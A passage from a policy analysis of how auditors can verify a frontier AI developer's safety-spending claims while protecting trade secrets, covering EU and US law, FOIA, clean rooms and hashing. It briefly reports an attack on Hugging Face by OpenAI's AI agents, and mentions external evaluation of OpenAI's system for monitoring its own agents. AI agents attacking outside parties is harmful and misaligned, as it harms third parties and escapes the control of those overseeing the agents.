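The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on who should decide when a company's claim of secrecy conflicts with someone's right to information. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The customer asked the company that ran the check how it had reached its result. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, but the company cited trade secrets and refused to explain fully.

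The court held that a company in this position must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority, as an Austrian provision generally did.

Margoni and King want the AI Office to use a similar procedure, which they call "authority-mediated trade secrecy". They apply it mainly to the summary of training data that developers must publish under the AI Act. A developer that wanted to leave something out would have to show that publishing it would reveal a trade secret. The AI Office or a national authority would review the claim and give reasons for its decision, which the developer could challenge in court. Even if the claim succeeded, the developer would have to publish a general description that readers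 could understand.

Margoni and King find support in *Antea Polska* (2022), a case about bidders for a public contract. The Court of Justice held that a public authority must ask for evidence and make its own assessment, rather than just accept a bidder's statement that its documents are secret. If the information is confidential, the authority should still disclose its essential content in a neutral form as far as possible. Margoni and King acknowledge that reviewing every claim takes staff, and that a shortage of staff could itself delay disclosure.

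Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, is more critical of the Act in *Secrecy Without Oversight*. He argues that regulators have to show that data are strictly necessary, while a company can often obstruct them merely by asserting that the data are confidential. He would give companies 30 days to justify such a claim, after which the regulator would automatically receive the material in a secure environment.

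Gauci's criticism seems too strong for general-purpose models. Article 78 restricts what authorities do with information they have obtained, but doesn't give a developer the right to refuse a lawful request. Article 91 requires the developer to "supply the information requested". Gauci also wrote before the implementing regulation, which now contains some of the deadlines and procedures he found missing. But he is right that a developer can dispute what is "strictly necessary", and one that wanted to delay an inquiry into its budget would probably try that first.

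The customer in *CK* had a legal right to an explanation, and the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Nobody has a comparable right to know a developer's safety share, so in a spending audit an authority would have no specific right to weigh against the developer's secret. The court's reasoning would help an outsider only if lawmakers first created a duty to disclose that share.

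The developer and the auditor could still copy the procedure in their contract. If they disagreed about whether the auditor needed the full file on P-117, an independent specialist whom both had chosen before the audit began could read it and decide within a few days. The developer would have agreed in advance to accept the decision, so it would no longer decide alone what to withhold.

### Auditors whom a developer hires

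Article 78 would probably not cover a private auditor whom a developer hired to check its public spending claim. The article applies to people "involved in the application of this Regulation" and to information they obtain in carrying out their tasks. The auditor would be performing a contract, and the Act doesn't require anyone to make such a claim or have it checked.

Recital 167 of the Act supports the same reading, though not conclusively. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties of their own. This one says that "all parties involved in the application of this Regulation" should respect confidentiality to ensure trustful cooperation between authorities. An evaluator who tests a model so that its developer can comply with the Act might just about count as such a party, but a spending auditor would have a much weaker case.

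The nondisclosure agreement therefore has to provide most of the confidentiality protection that Article 78 provides for information held by the Commission. National laws based on the Trade Secrets Directive would also give the developer remedies if the auditor misused its trade secrets, and the directive's exceptions would protect an auditor who exposed wrongdoing in the public interest.

The Commission could request the audit report from the developer under Article 91 if it needed the report to assess compliance, and a private agreement between the developer and the auditor would not prevent this. The Commission would have to protect its copy under Article 78, but only the contract and general law would protect the auditor's copy.

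The Commission could also appoint the same auditor as one of its independent experts, which would bind the auditor to the statutory duties of secrecy. But the appointment would be to evaluate a model, and the auditor's recent contract with the developer would count against its independence. To bring a spending audit fully under Article 78, lawmakers would have to add a duty to report safety spending and make checking those reports a task assigned by the Act.

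## US audit laws and the risk of release as public records

Congress has not passed a law on audits of frontier developers, so the binding US rules come from the states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require such audits. California and New York require developers to disclose safety information but not to hire an auditor, and California has also passed a law to register AI auditors. A bill in Congress would require audits nationwide. When any of these laws requires a developer to send records to a government, members of the public can ask the government for copies, a risk that sharing records with a private auditor doesn't create.

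### Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each year, an independent third party must check whether each developer with annual revenue above $500 million has followed the Act's rules on its safety framework, a published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The confidentiality terms described here come from the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the final wording may differ in places.

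The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of anything it published under the Act. It may restrict how the auditor uses them, for example by limiting note-taking, forbidding copies or requiring the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The Act sets no limit on how strict these restrictions can be. The auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, but not the restrictions it worked under.

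The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It may restrict the auditor to protect "confidential business information", but it may not redact the report on that ground. The number of safety staff, for example, might have to stay in the published version if it didn't qualify as a trade secret.

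The developer must describe and justify its redactions and keep the removed text for five years, but the Act assigns no one to check the redactions. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the attorney general would probably need to obtain the full text through an investigation to prove that the developer had hidden an embarrassing finding.

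The Act exempts an unredacted report or the auditor's working papers from Illinois's public-records law if they reach the state. The exemption covers papers the auditor prepared, but apparently not payroll files or compute logs that an investigator obtained directly from the developer.

### California and New York

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. Neither this law nor New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires annual third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but allow redactions. Without an audit, no independent reader routinely compares the published text with the original.

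SB 53 permits redactions on much the same grounds as the Illinois Act and requires developers to explain them. Developers send incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these from public-records requests. But developers have to report few incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The three outside researchers therefore investigated under terms agreed with OpenAI, which let the company remove any non-public information from their report. The Illinois Act would not allow such broad redactions in a required audit.

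California's auditor registry law will apply from January 2029. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with the Government Operations Agency. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The report must describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". The auditor must keep the documentation behind its results for at least ten years.

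An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred registered auditors from revealing a client's confidential information without written permission, except in cases such as a subpoena, an official inquiry or a professional review, but lawmakers removed that clause. Accountants still have their profession's duty of confidentiality, but other registered auditors have none under this law. The agency can adopt further rules on professional conduct, which might restore the duty. It can also obtain information it reasonably needs to investigate an auditor for misconduct, and this could include working papers containing a client's confidential information. AB 1405 has no public-records exemption for such papers, so the state would have to rely on its general exemptions to withhold them.

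AB 1405 wouldn't cover a voluntary audit of the invented developer's 20% claim, since no California law requires the developer to substantiate it. The auditor wouldn't have to register, and its duty of confidence would have to come from the nondisclosure agreement instead.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

Sponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

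The bill has two levels of scrutiny. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

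| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor may see | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Necessary records, staff and systems | Necessary records, staff and systems, all unredacted |
| The developer may impose | Limits on notes and copies; reading on site | The same limits as in Illinois | Reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets |
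| The government receives | The redacted report | The redacted report and an unredacted copy | The full report, and supporting material on request |
| The public receives | A summary and the redacted report | A summary and the redacted report | A summary and the redacted report |
| Who checks redactions | Nobody named | Nobody named | A Commerce Department official, if another official or the department itself raises a concern |

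The rules for licensed assessments would suit a spending audit best. The assessor would have to describe any material limit on its access, and would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could complain that a redaction was too broad. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position, would then have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the full text in private. The Under Secretary could also start a review without a complaint, but the auditor and the public would have no right to request a review.

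Under the bill, material from licensed assessments is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) when the developer or assessor discloses it to the Under Secretary. A developer that redacts its annual audit report must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, but the bill has no special exemption for that copy. This may be a drafting mistake, because another clause gives officials access only to the redacted version, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) refers to the developer sending the redacted report.

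State attorneys general could also sign up to receive assessment reports. The bill is unclear about whether they would get full or redacted copies, and its exemption doesn't mention state public-records laws.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection has some force given the gaps in H.R. 9925, but lawmakers could close them without abandoning the audits by extending the exemption to every government copy.

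### Whether these laws reach spending

None of these laws requires a developer to report what it spends on safety. H.R. 9925 uses AI development spending only to determine which companies it covers. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said this approach would let smaller companies avoid blanket requirements, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill's definition combines training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation in one total, so a company could pass the $10 billion threshold whether it spent $100 million or $3 billion on safety.

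An auditor might still get access to some spending records indirectly. Both the Illinois Act and the bill's annual audit require an assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. An auditor could reasonably ask whether those staff had a budget, but probably could not reasonably request a year of job logs.

The safety framework offers a better route, because developers must comply with what they write in it. If the invented developer's framework promised 20% of research compute to safety, an auditor checking compliance would need evidence of that share and could ask for compute and project records. This gives the developer a reason to make the promise in a blog post instead. A false blog post might still break the Illinois ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but the annual auditor wouldn't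 have to check it.

H.R. 9925 could also make this gap harder to fill. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including outside verification of work to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would probably displace the Illinois audit and could block a state law requiring audits of spending on that work.

### Public-records requests

Unlike a private auditor, a federal agency that holds a developer's compute logs must answer a rival's FOIA request for them, even if the rival gives no reason, and must release the logs unless an exemption applies.

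FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers requested the raw data from a government-funded diabetes study. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because the agency had never obtained them, though it had the right to. If an official read compute logs at a developer's office and took no copy, outsiders could probably request only the official's own notes.

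Banks have their own FOIA exemption, but AI developers would rely mainly on Exemption 4. It covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. A separate exemption for personal privacy would usually protect individual salaries and medical details.

For decades, many courts treated information that a company had to give the government as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to collect such information. The Supreme Court rejected the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The trial court found that releasing the figures might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm,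 and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

The hypothetical developer's compute logs would very likely pass this test if an agency promised in writing to keep them private. Its true safety headcount might also pass, even if release would only embarrass the developer. *Argus Leader* therefore gives developers more reason to trust federal agencies with their records, but it also helps agencies withhold facts that would merely correct a false impression.

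A 2016 amendment to FOIA may limit this effect. Under it, an agency can normally withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Judges have disagreed about whether the loss of confidentiality is enough harm or whether release must also damage the company commercially. The request in *Argus Leader* predated the amendment, so the Supreme Court didn't settle the point.

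### Penalties for federal officials

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold information but doesn't require it to. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1905, usually forbids the release. It bars federal officials from disclosing trade secrets and certain other business information that they learn through their work, unless the disclosure is authorised by law. It specifically covers the amount or source of a company's "income, profits, losses, or expenditures", so it applies to a safety budget even if the budget isn't a trade secret. An official who breaks this law can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be dismissed.

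In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue directly under this law, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. Agencies must generally warn a company before releasing information that may be confidential, which gives it time to object or sue.

Section 1905 doesn't bind state officials, and it ordinarily wouldn't bind a private auditor or the staff of a licensed verification organisation. Private auditors and verification staff don't become federal employees just because the government requires or licenses their work.

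### Competitive harm under Illinois law

Illinois's general public-records exemption for business information is narrower than Exemption 4. It applies only if the company claimed confidentiality when it supplied the information and release is likely to cause the company competitive harm. If a requester sues, the state agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the exemption applies.

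Suppose the Illinois attorney general investigated the 20% claim and obtained the developer's count of its safety staff. A federal agency could probably withhold the count as information the developer customarily kept private. To withhold it, Illinois would have to show that rivals could use it to the developer's disadvantage, which would be difficult for a single total. An exemption for investigations might delay release while the case was open, but the developer couldn't rely on it afterwards. The developer could protect more sensitive records, such as the compute logs, by marking them confidential and explaining what a rival could learn from them.

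### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and sets no terms for the outside review, such as which records the reviewer may see, what a company may withhold or whether anyone outside the company will receive the report.

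A developer could therefore satisfy the accord with a review that only its board read. It could also hire an auditor to test its safety spending and publish the result, but the developer and auditor would have to write every confidentiality term themselves. An accord also cannot create a FOIA exemption, which requires an act of Congress.

### Keeping records with the developer or sending copies to the state

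Illinois mostly leaves the records with the developer and requires only the redacted report to be shared. This limits the number of copies, gives the public little to request, and reduces the damage from a government data breach. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed breaches that had exposed information about more than 21 million people, including federal workers and applicants for security clearances. A developer's employees would have good reason to object if an agency wanted to store their payroll records permanently.

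The drawback is that the state has to trust the developer's redactions and the auditor's judgment. If the developer removed the sentence giving a safety share of 9%, officials reading the redacted report might never know. They would also struggle to re-examine an audit years later if the developer had lost or deleted the records, though a legal duty to preserve them would help.

Sending copies to the state under a statutory exemption lets officials check the redactions, question the auditor's reasoning and compare developers. It also gives some support to an auditor who fears losing a client, because someone else can see the finding. But more people will hold the developer's secrets, and a later legislature could narrow the exemption. Copies may also reach other agencies that the exemption doesn't cover, a weakness already in H.R. 9925.

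For a spending audit, the full report is much more useful to officials than the raw records and safer for them to hold. It might contain the 9% figure, the reasons for excluding P-117 and a few computing totals, but not 2,000 pay records or a year of job logs. A law could require the auditor to send the full report to one agency, exempt that report from disclosure no matter who held it, and make the developer keep the underlying records for five years in case officials needed to inspect them.

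## Choosing where and how the records are examined

Contracts and secrecy laws mostly punish a leak after it has happened. Controlling where and how the auditor reads the records can prevent some leaks, because nobody can email a file from a computer that has no network connection. But such restrictions also make it harder for an honest auditor to search, sort and compare records and add up figures. The developer and the auditor therefore have to decide how much inconvenience to accept to protect each kind of record.

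### Six settings, from loosest to tightest

| Setting | Leak it prevents | Audit work it hinders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies sent to the auditor | None, beyond what the auditor's own security prevents | None | Securing the auditor's computers |
| Remote data room | Bulk copying; files left on a lost laptop | Calculations, if readers can only view pages | A subscription and some days of preparation |
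| Developer's laptop, used outside | Copying to other devices or accounts, if the developer blocks it | Using the auditor's own software; keeping draft findings private | Laptops and technical support |
| Supervised reading on site | Photographs; use of a stolen password from elsewhere | Long or unplanned searches; frank interviews | Travel and an escort's time |
| Isolated clean room | Electronic transfer of any kind | Comparison with outside records; help from absent colleagues | A room, computers and someone to check what leaves |
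| Query system | Anyone seeing individual entries | Noticing odd entries and tracing them to originals | Building and testing the system |

Sending copies is the most convenient arrangement, but the developer's records are then only as safe as the auditor's least secure computer. Hurel and colleagues give the example of Meta, which sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files. The full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

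A remote data room is a website where the auditor reads files that stay on a server. The owner usually turns off downloading and printing, stamps each page with the reader's name, and logs who opened what. A reader can still photograph the screen, which endangers some records far more than others. A single photograph could capture a paragraph explaining a new training method. If a developer's compute log had five million entries and each screen showed 50, copying the whole log would take 100,000 photographs, or about 500 hours at one every 18 seconds.

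A laptop that the developer manages can block USB drives and personal email, but a determined person may get around the blocks. US prosecutors said a Google engineer copied confidential text into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Managing an auditor's laptop could also let the developer read the auditor's draft findings.

Supervised reading on site takes up employees' time as well as auditors' time. If each of the invented developer's auditors needed an escort throughout, tracing 100 entries would take 50 working days of the auditors' time and another 50 of employees' time.

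In a query system, the auditor asks for a figure, such as the hours under all safety projects, and receives only the answer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe a similar kind of access to AI models, in which evaluators can run any process on a model without copying it. As with payroll totals, someone could still subtract one answer from another. Both they and Hurel and colleagues list differential privacy as a safeguard. It adds a random error to each answer, large enough to mask the effect of any one record. In the standard method for totals, the average size of the error is:

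average error = largest change one record can make ÷ ε

The number ε sets the level of privacy, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but more error. With ε at 1, a count of 250 safety staff would be off by about one person on average, because adding or removing one person changes the count by one. But if a single project can use 10 million accelerator-hours, the developer's total for safety work would be off by 10 million hours on average. An auditor could easily calculate safety's share of computing as 10% or 30% when the true share was 20%. Differential privacy therefore works well for headcounts but badly for the computing used by a few large projects.

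### Several meanings of "clean room"

The phrase "clean room" can cause confusion in an audit contract because different trades use it for different things. Outside auditing, it may not mean a place to read records.

Software companies use the term "clean room" for a way of imitating a rival's program without copying its code. In the 1980s, companies that wanted to make computers compatible with IBM's had one group of engineers study IBM's code and describe what it did. A second group, which had never seen the code, then wrote a new program from the description.

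In advertising, a "data clean room" is usually an online service, closer to a query system than to a physical room. A retailer and a television company might use one to match their customer lists and learn how many customers they share, without exchanging names. Merger lawyers use the phrase for a set of files that only a few approved people may open.

The contract should describe who may enter, what they can see, which software they can use and what they may take out. If it said only "clean room", the developer could give an auditor who expected to read files an online service that returns only totals.

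### How US patent courts protect source code

In a US patent case, a company may have to show its source code to a rival suing it. The rival's experts need to understand how the code works, but the company fears that the rival will copy it. Courts have dealt with this conflict for many years, so their rules are a tested model for records that outsiders must read but should not keep.

The Northern District of California, the federal court that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a template titled *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. It has three levels of secrecy, including an optional one for source code. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, such orders must keep highly sensitive information from the other side's competitive decision-makers as well as from the public.

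Under the template's source-code rules, the company loads its code onto a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other machines. The computer sits in a secured room, often at the company's lawyers' office. Experts can search and read the code but may not copy it onto a device. The company may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record, copy or transmit anything. If the experts need part of the code for a court filing, they can request a limited number of printed pages, but not just because paper is easier to read. Their side must lock the pages away, may not scan them, and must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

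In 2013 the court approved some additional restrictions to protect Apple, according to *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, a case summary by the law firm K&L Gates. The court banned mobile phones and other recording devices from the review, though Apple promised to provide a landline. The experts had to take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. The court also kept the template's rule that if Apple challenged a request for paper copies, the other side had to justify the request.

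An auditor examining spending should be wary of taking notes on the developer's computer, because the notes would show the developer which entries looked suspicious. The auditor could encrypt the notes and keep the only key, or write in a notebook with numbered pages, which an outside lawyer would check for secrets at the end of the audit.

The template lets a company open a large collection of documents for inspection before anyone has sorted them by secrecy. During the inspection, both sides treat everything as highly confidential, and afterwards the company marks only the documents that the other side wants to copy. A developer could therefore open a whole project archive without first spending weeks marking it. If the other side challenges a marking, the company has at most 21 days to ask the court to uphold it, or the marking lapses. The company must also persuade the court that the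 secrecy is justified.

Parts of the template would fit an audit poorly. It defines an expert as someone who has never worked for either party or a party's competitor, and isn't expected to. This would exclude many of the people best able to tell safety research from product research, because they learned to do so at a frontier developer. An audit also has no judge, so the parties would need an independent specialist to settle disputes.

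A patent expert mostly reads code, whereas the auditor has to match millions of computing jobs with project codes and cloud bills. The computer in the room would therefore need database software, and the auditor should be able to bring in bills and short programs after a security check.

### Clean teams in mergers

Patent rules control the room and the computer where records are examined. Companies planning a merger rely more on controlling who sees the records and what those people may pass on.

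Two rivals that want to merge may need to compare prices, customers and costs to judge the deal. They remain competitors until it closes, and if it collapses, each will still know what it learned about the other. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, settled a case against Insilco, a maker of aluminium tubes that had obtained a competitor's prices for individual customers before buying its business. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for acting too early in its purchase of PT Portugal. The Commission's evidence included exchanges of sensitive commercial information. EU courts later reduced the fine slightly.

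To avoid this, merging companies often appoint a clean team of outside consultants and lawyers. The team may also include retired staff, or employees who have no role in sales, pricing or purchasing. Its members sign an agreement, receive both companies' detailed data and do the calculations. Competition lawyers check the results before managers see them. Managers might learn that the merged company would save $30 million to $40 million a year on parts, but not what either company pays a particular supplier. If the deal fails, the agreement may keep employees who were on the team out of pricing and sales jobs for some time.

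A spending audit could use a small clean team to read project records. Two people might read the full file on P-117, the 5-million-hour training run. They would tell their colleagues only that the run served two purposes and what share of its hours counted as safety work under the agreed rule. The other auditors could then finish the calculation without learning the training method.

A company about to pay for a merger usually wants an accurate estimate of the savings, while a developer that has published a safety share has a reason to want one particular answer. The developer's lawyers could therefore check the team's result for trade secrets but should have no say in how the team classified the project. Because nobody else on the audit would read the file, each of the two readers should also write down a classification before hearing the other's.

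### RUSI's framework for access to frontier AI

Neither precedent was written for AI developers. Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, with support from Google. They drew on three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI developers. The framework covers private evaluators who test models, not spending audits or government inspections.

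They identify seven security threats. An adversary could steal the model itself, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get around its safety controls. Giving outsiders access can also lead to accidental exposure, stolen login details, and accounts that stay open after the work has ended. Any of these could help someone use the model's capabilities to cause harm.

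Any auditor who works on the developer's systems brings the risk of accidents, stolen logins and forgotten accounts. Hurel and colleagues mention thieves who stole the digital tokens connecting an outside chatbot to companies' Salesforce accounts and used them to take large volumes of customer data. An auditor of spending can't tamper with a model by reading payroll, but project records could help someone build a similar model. The framework rates access to training data as a high risk for this kind of copying because the methods behind the data amount to a blueprint. Full project files contain many of the same methods.

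The framework sorts access into types, such as questioning a model, reading its internal workings or using the computers that run it, and into three levels of depth. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model, while at the highest they can see its weights, training data and internal documents. A spending audit could have similar levels: totals, then the coded extract, then the original records. Hurel and colleagues say that every type of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals carries the most.

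Developers would be responsible for the technical protections, such as isolated environments from which nobody can export data, physical security keys and logins that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for the contract and for most procedures, such as screening staff, reviewing records of each session and closing accounts at the end. Developers would also check an evaluator's own security before granting access.

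The paper recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on what "adequate access" means and develop common standards for granting, monitoring and ending it, with help from cybersecurity specialists. It also suggests that developers share information about real incidents so that everyone can correct the risk ratings. For now, the ratings are based on expert judgment and published cases, and the paper calls them indicative.

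All seven threats are to the developer or its model. None involves a developer watching an evaluator's searches or altering the records the evaluator sees, although Hurel and colleagues do warn that restricted access makes evaluations less useful. A spending audit would have to add both threats, because the developer has an interest in the result.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a strict form of on-site access in 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

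In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". The pilot shows that a developer can accommodate two people on site for three weeks. The Hugging Face investigation also took place on site, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Close supervision would take a lot of staff time during longer stays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a later arrangement in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Escorting each of them all day would take about 500 working days.

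A spending auditor could accept the pilot's rules on devices without losing much. An escort in the corridor would also do little harm, but one who sat in on interviews might make employees less frank, and one who watched the auditor choose project files could warn the teams involved.

The evaluators assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI continued to expand it. A spending audit needs a similar cut-off date. The developer should make a fixed copy of the year's records before the auditor arrives, so that nobody can change a project code during the audit.

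The pilot also restricted publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently reveal what it had redacted, though they expected more openness in future evaluations. A spending auditor could agree to keep the devices in the building without accepting these limits on publication.

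The larger gap is in which records assessors can see. OpenAI's list for its November assessors, which thezvi quotes, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, but doesn't mention payroll, budgets or the division of computing between projects. A spending auditor would have to negotiate access to those from the beginning.

### What cryptography can add

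A secure room protects records from the auditor but doesn't show whether the developer altered them before the auditor arrived. A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file, can help detect such changes. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one digit in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

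Each night, the invented developer could calculate the hash of that day's compute log and lodge it with a law firm. The firm couldn't read the log from the hash. After the year ended, the auditor would recalculate the hashes from the developer's logs and compare them. If the developer had moved P-117 from "product" to "safety" in the meantime, the codes would no longer match. Each night's hash could also include the one before:

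today's hash = hash of (today's log + yesterday's hash)

The law firm would then have to keep only the latest hash, because a change to any earlier day would alter it.

A variation called a Merkle tree lets the auditor check one entry without seeing the rest. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. For a million entries this takes 20 rounds. The developer can later prove that an entry was in the log by showing it with 20 other hashes. Before hashing, the developer should add a random number to each entry, because otherwise someone could guess a hidden entry by hashing every likely combination of user, project and hours.

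Hashing takes little effort, but the developer has to start at the beginning of the year, because a hash lodged in December can't reveal a change that someone made in March. Hashing also can't reveal a job that the system never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

Other methods let people calculate a total without seeing the figures behind it. In one, the developer adds a random number, called a mask, to each figure. One firm receives the masked figures and another the masks. Suppose three safety projects used 3, 7 and 10 million hours, and the masks are 41, 18 and 66. The first firm adds 44, 25 and 76 to get 145. The second adds the masks to get 125. The difference is the true total of 20 million hours. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that neither firm can learn anything from its own figures.

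Researchers at Boston University used a method of this kind to help the Boston Women's Workforce Council measure pay gaps. The data came from dozens of employers with more than 100,000 employees in total, and no employer had to reveal its own figures. An auditor might do the same for several AI developers that were willing to publish only a combined total.

A secure enclave offers another way to calculate a total in private. It is an isolated part of a computer's processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read the data inside. The chip can produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running, so the auditor can check that it is the one both sides agreed to. However, people with physical access to the machine have broken into enclaves. In October 2025, academics showed they could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than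 $1,000. An enclave for an audit should therefore run on a neutral company's computer, outside the developer's building.

None of these methods can show that work the developer labelled as safety was safety work. Suppose the developer gave P-117 a safety code on the day it started, although the run was mainly for a product. The hashes would match because nobody changed the label, and the masked calculation and the enclave would both add the run's 5 million hours to the safety total. Hashes can show that the developer chose the label before it knew the year's total, but someone still has to read the project's file and talk to the people who worked on it to check whether the label is accurate.

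### A setting for each kind of record

The payroll extract could go in a remote data room with a working spreadsheet, because it has no names or salaries and the auditor needs to sort and count its entries. For the employees in the sample, the auditor should see the original staff files and bank payment records on site, under supervision. This would cost little, and accountants could do most of the work from their own offices.

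Project records need stricter control over who sees them, because a reader can remember a valuable idea without copying anything. Two named readers should examine the files on site, on a computer without a network connection, and pass on only each project's classification and a short reason for it. They should interview staff in a separate room with no escort present. For files on weapons misuse, the readers may need a specialist whom the developer has screened. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a developer's own head of audit could work with outside specialists, which makes it easier to give each person a different level of access. But an employee should not be the only reader of a file that is decisive evidence for or against a public claim.

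Auditors should examine compute records in an isolated clean room with database software, where they can run calculations on every entry and compare the results with cloud bills. A query system that returned only totals would expose less, but an auditor using it might never notice that hundreds of jobs had moved from a product code to a safety code in the same week. Only totals should leave the clean room, after an outside lawyer has checked them for secrets. The developer should deposit hashes of its logs from the first day of the year.

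## Testing the evidence when access is restricted

Locked rooms and coded records limit where an auditor works and how much of a file the auditor can read, but they don't have to prevent the auditor from finding out whether a claim is true. To do that, the auditor needs a complete list of the records, freedom to choose which entries to test, the original record for each chosen entry, private conversations with staff, and working papers that another auditor could follow. Developers' usual restrictions interfere with all of these, but the developer and auditor can resolve most of the conflicts before the audit starts.

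### A complete list of records

A developer worried about secrecy may want to leave its most sensitive projects out of the records it gives the auditor. The auditor then can't calculate a share of total hours, because the total is missing. The developer could instead list every project by code and number of hours, including those the auditor may not open. A line reading "P-204, 3 million hours, withheld" would reveal very little to a rival and would keep those hours in the total.

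To check that the list is complete, the auditor can pick lines from the cloud provider's bill and look for the matching jobs. The developer can black out the prices, since only the hours matter. If the developer owns its chips, the auditor can count them. Suppose the invented developer's inventory shows 15,000 chips reserved for research:

15,000 chips × 8,760 hours in a year = 131.4 million accelerator-hours

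The list accounts for 100 million, so the developer has to explain the other 31.4 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken, and maintenance records should show this. But an unlisted product run could also explain the gap.

### The missing Hugging Face transcripts

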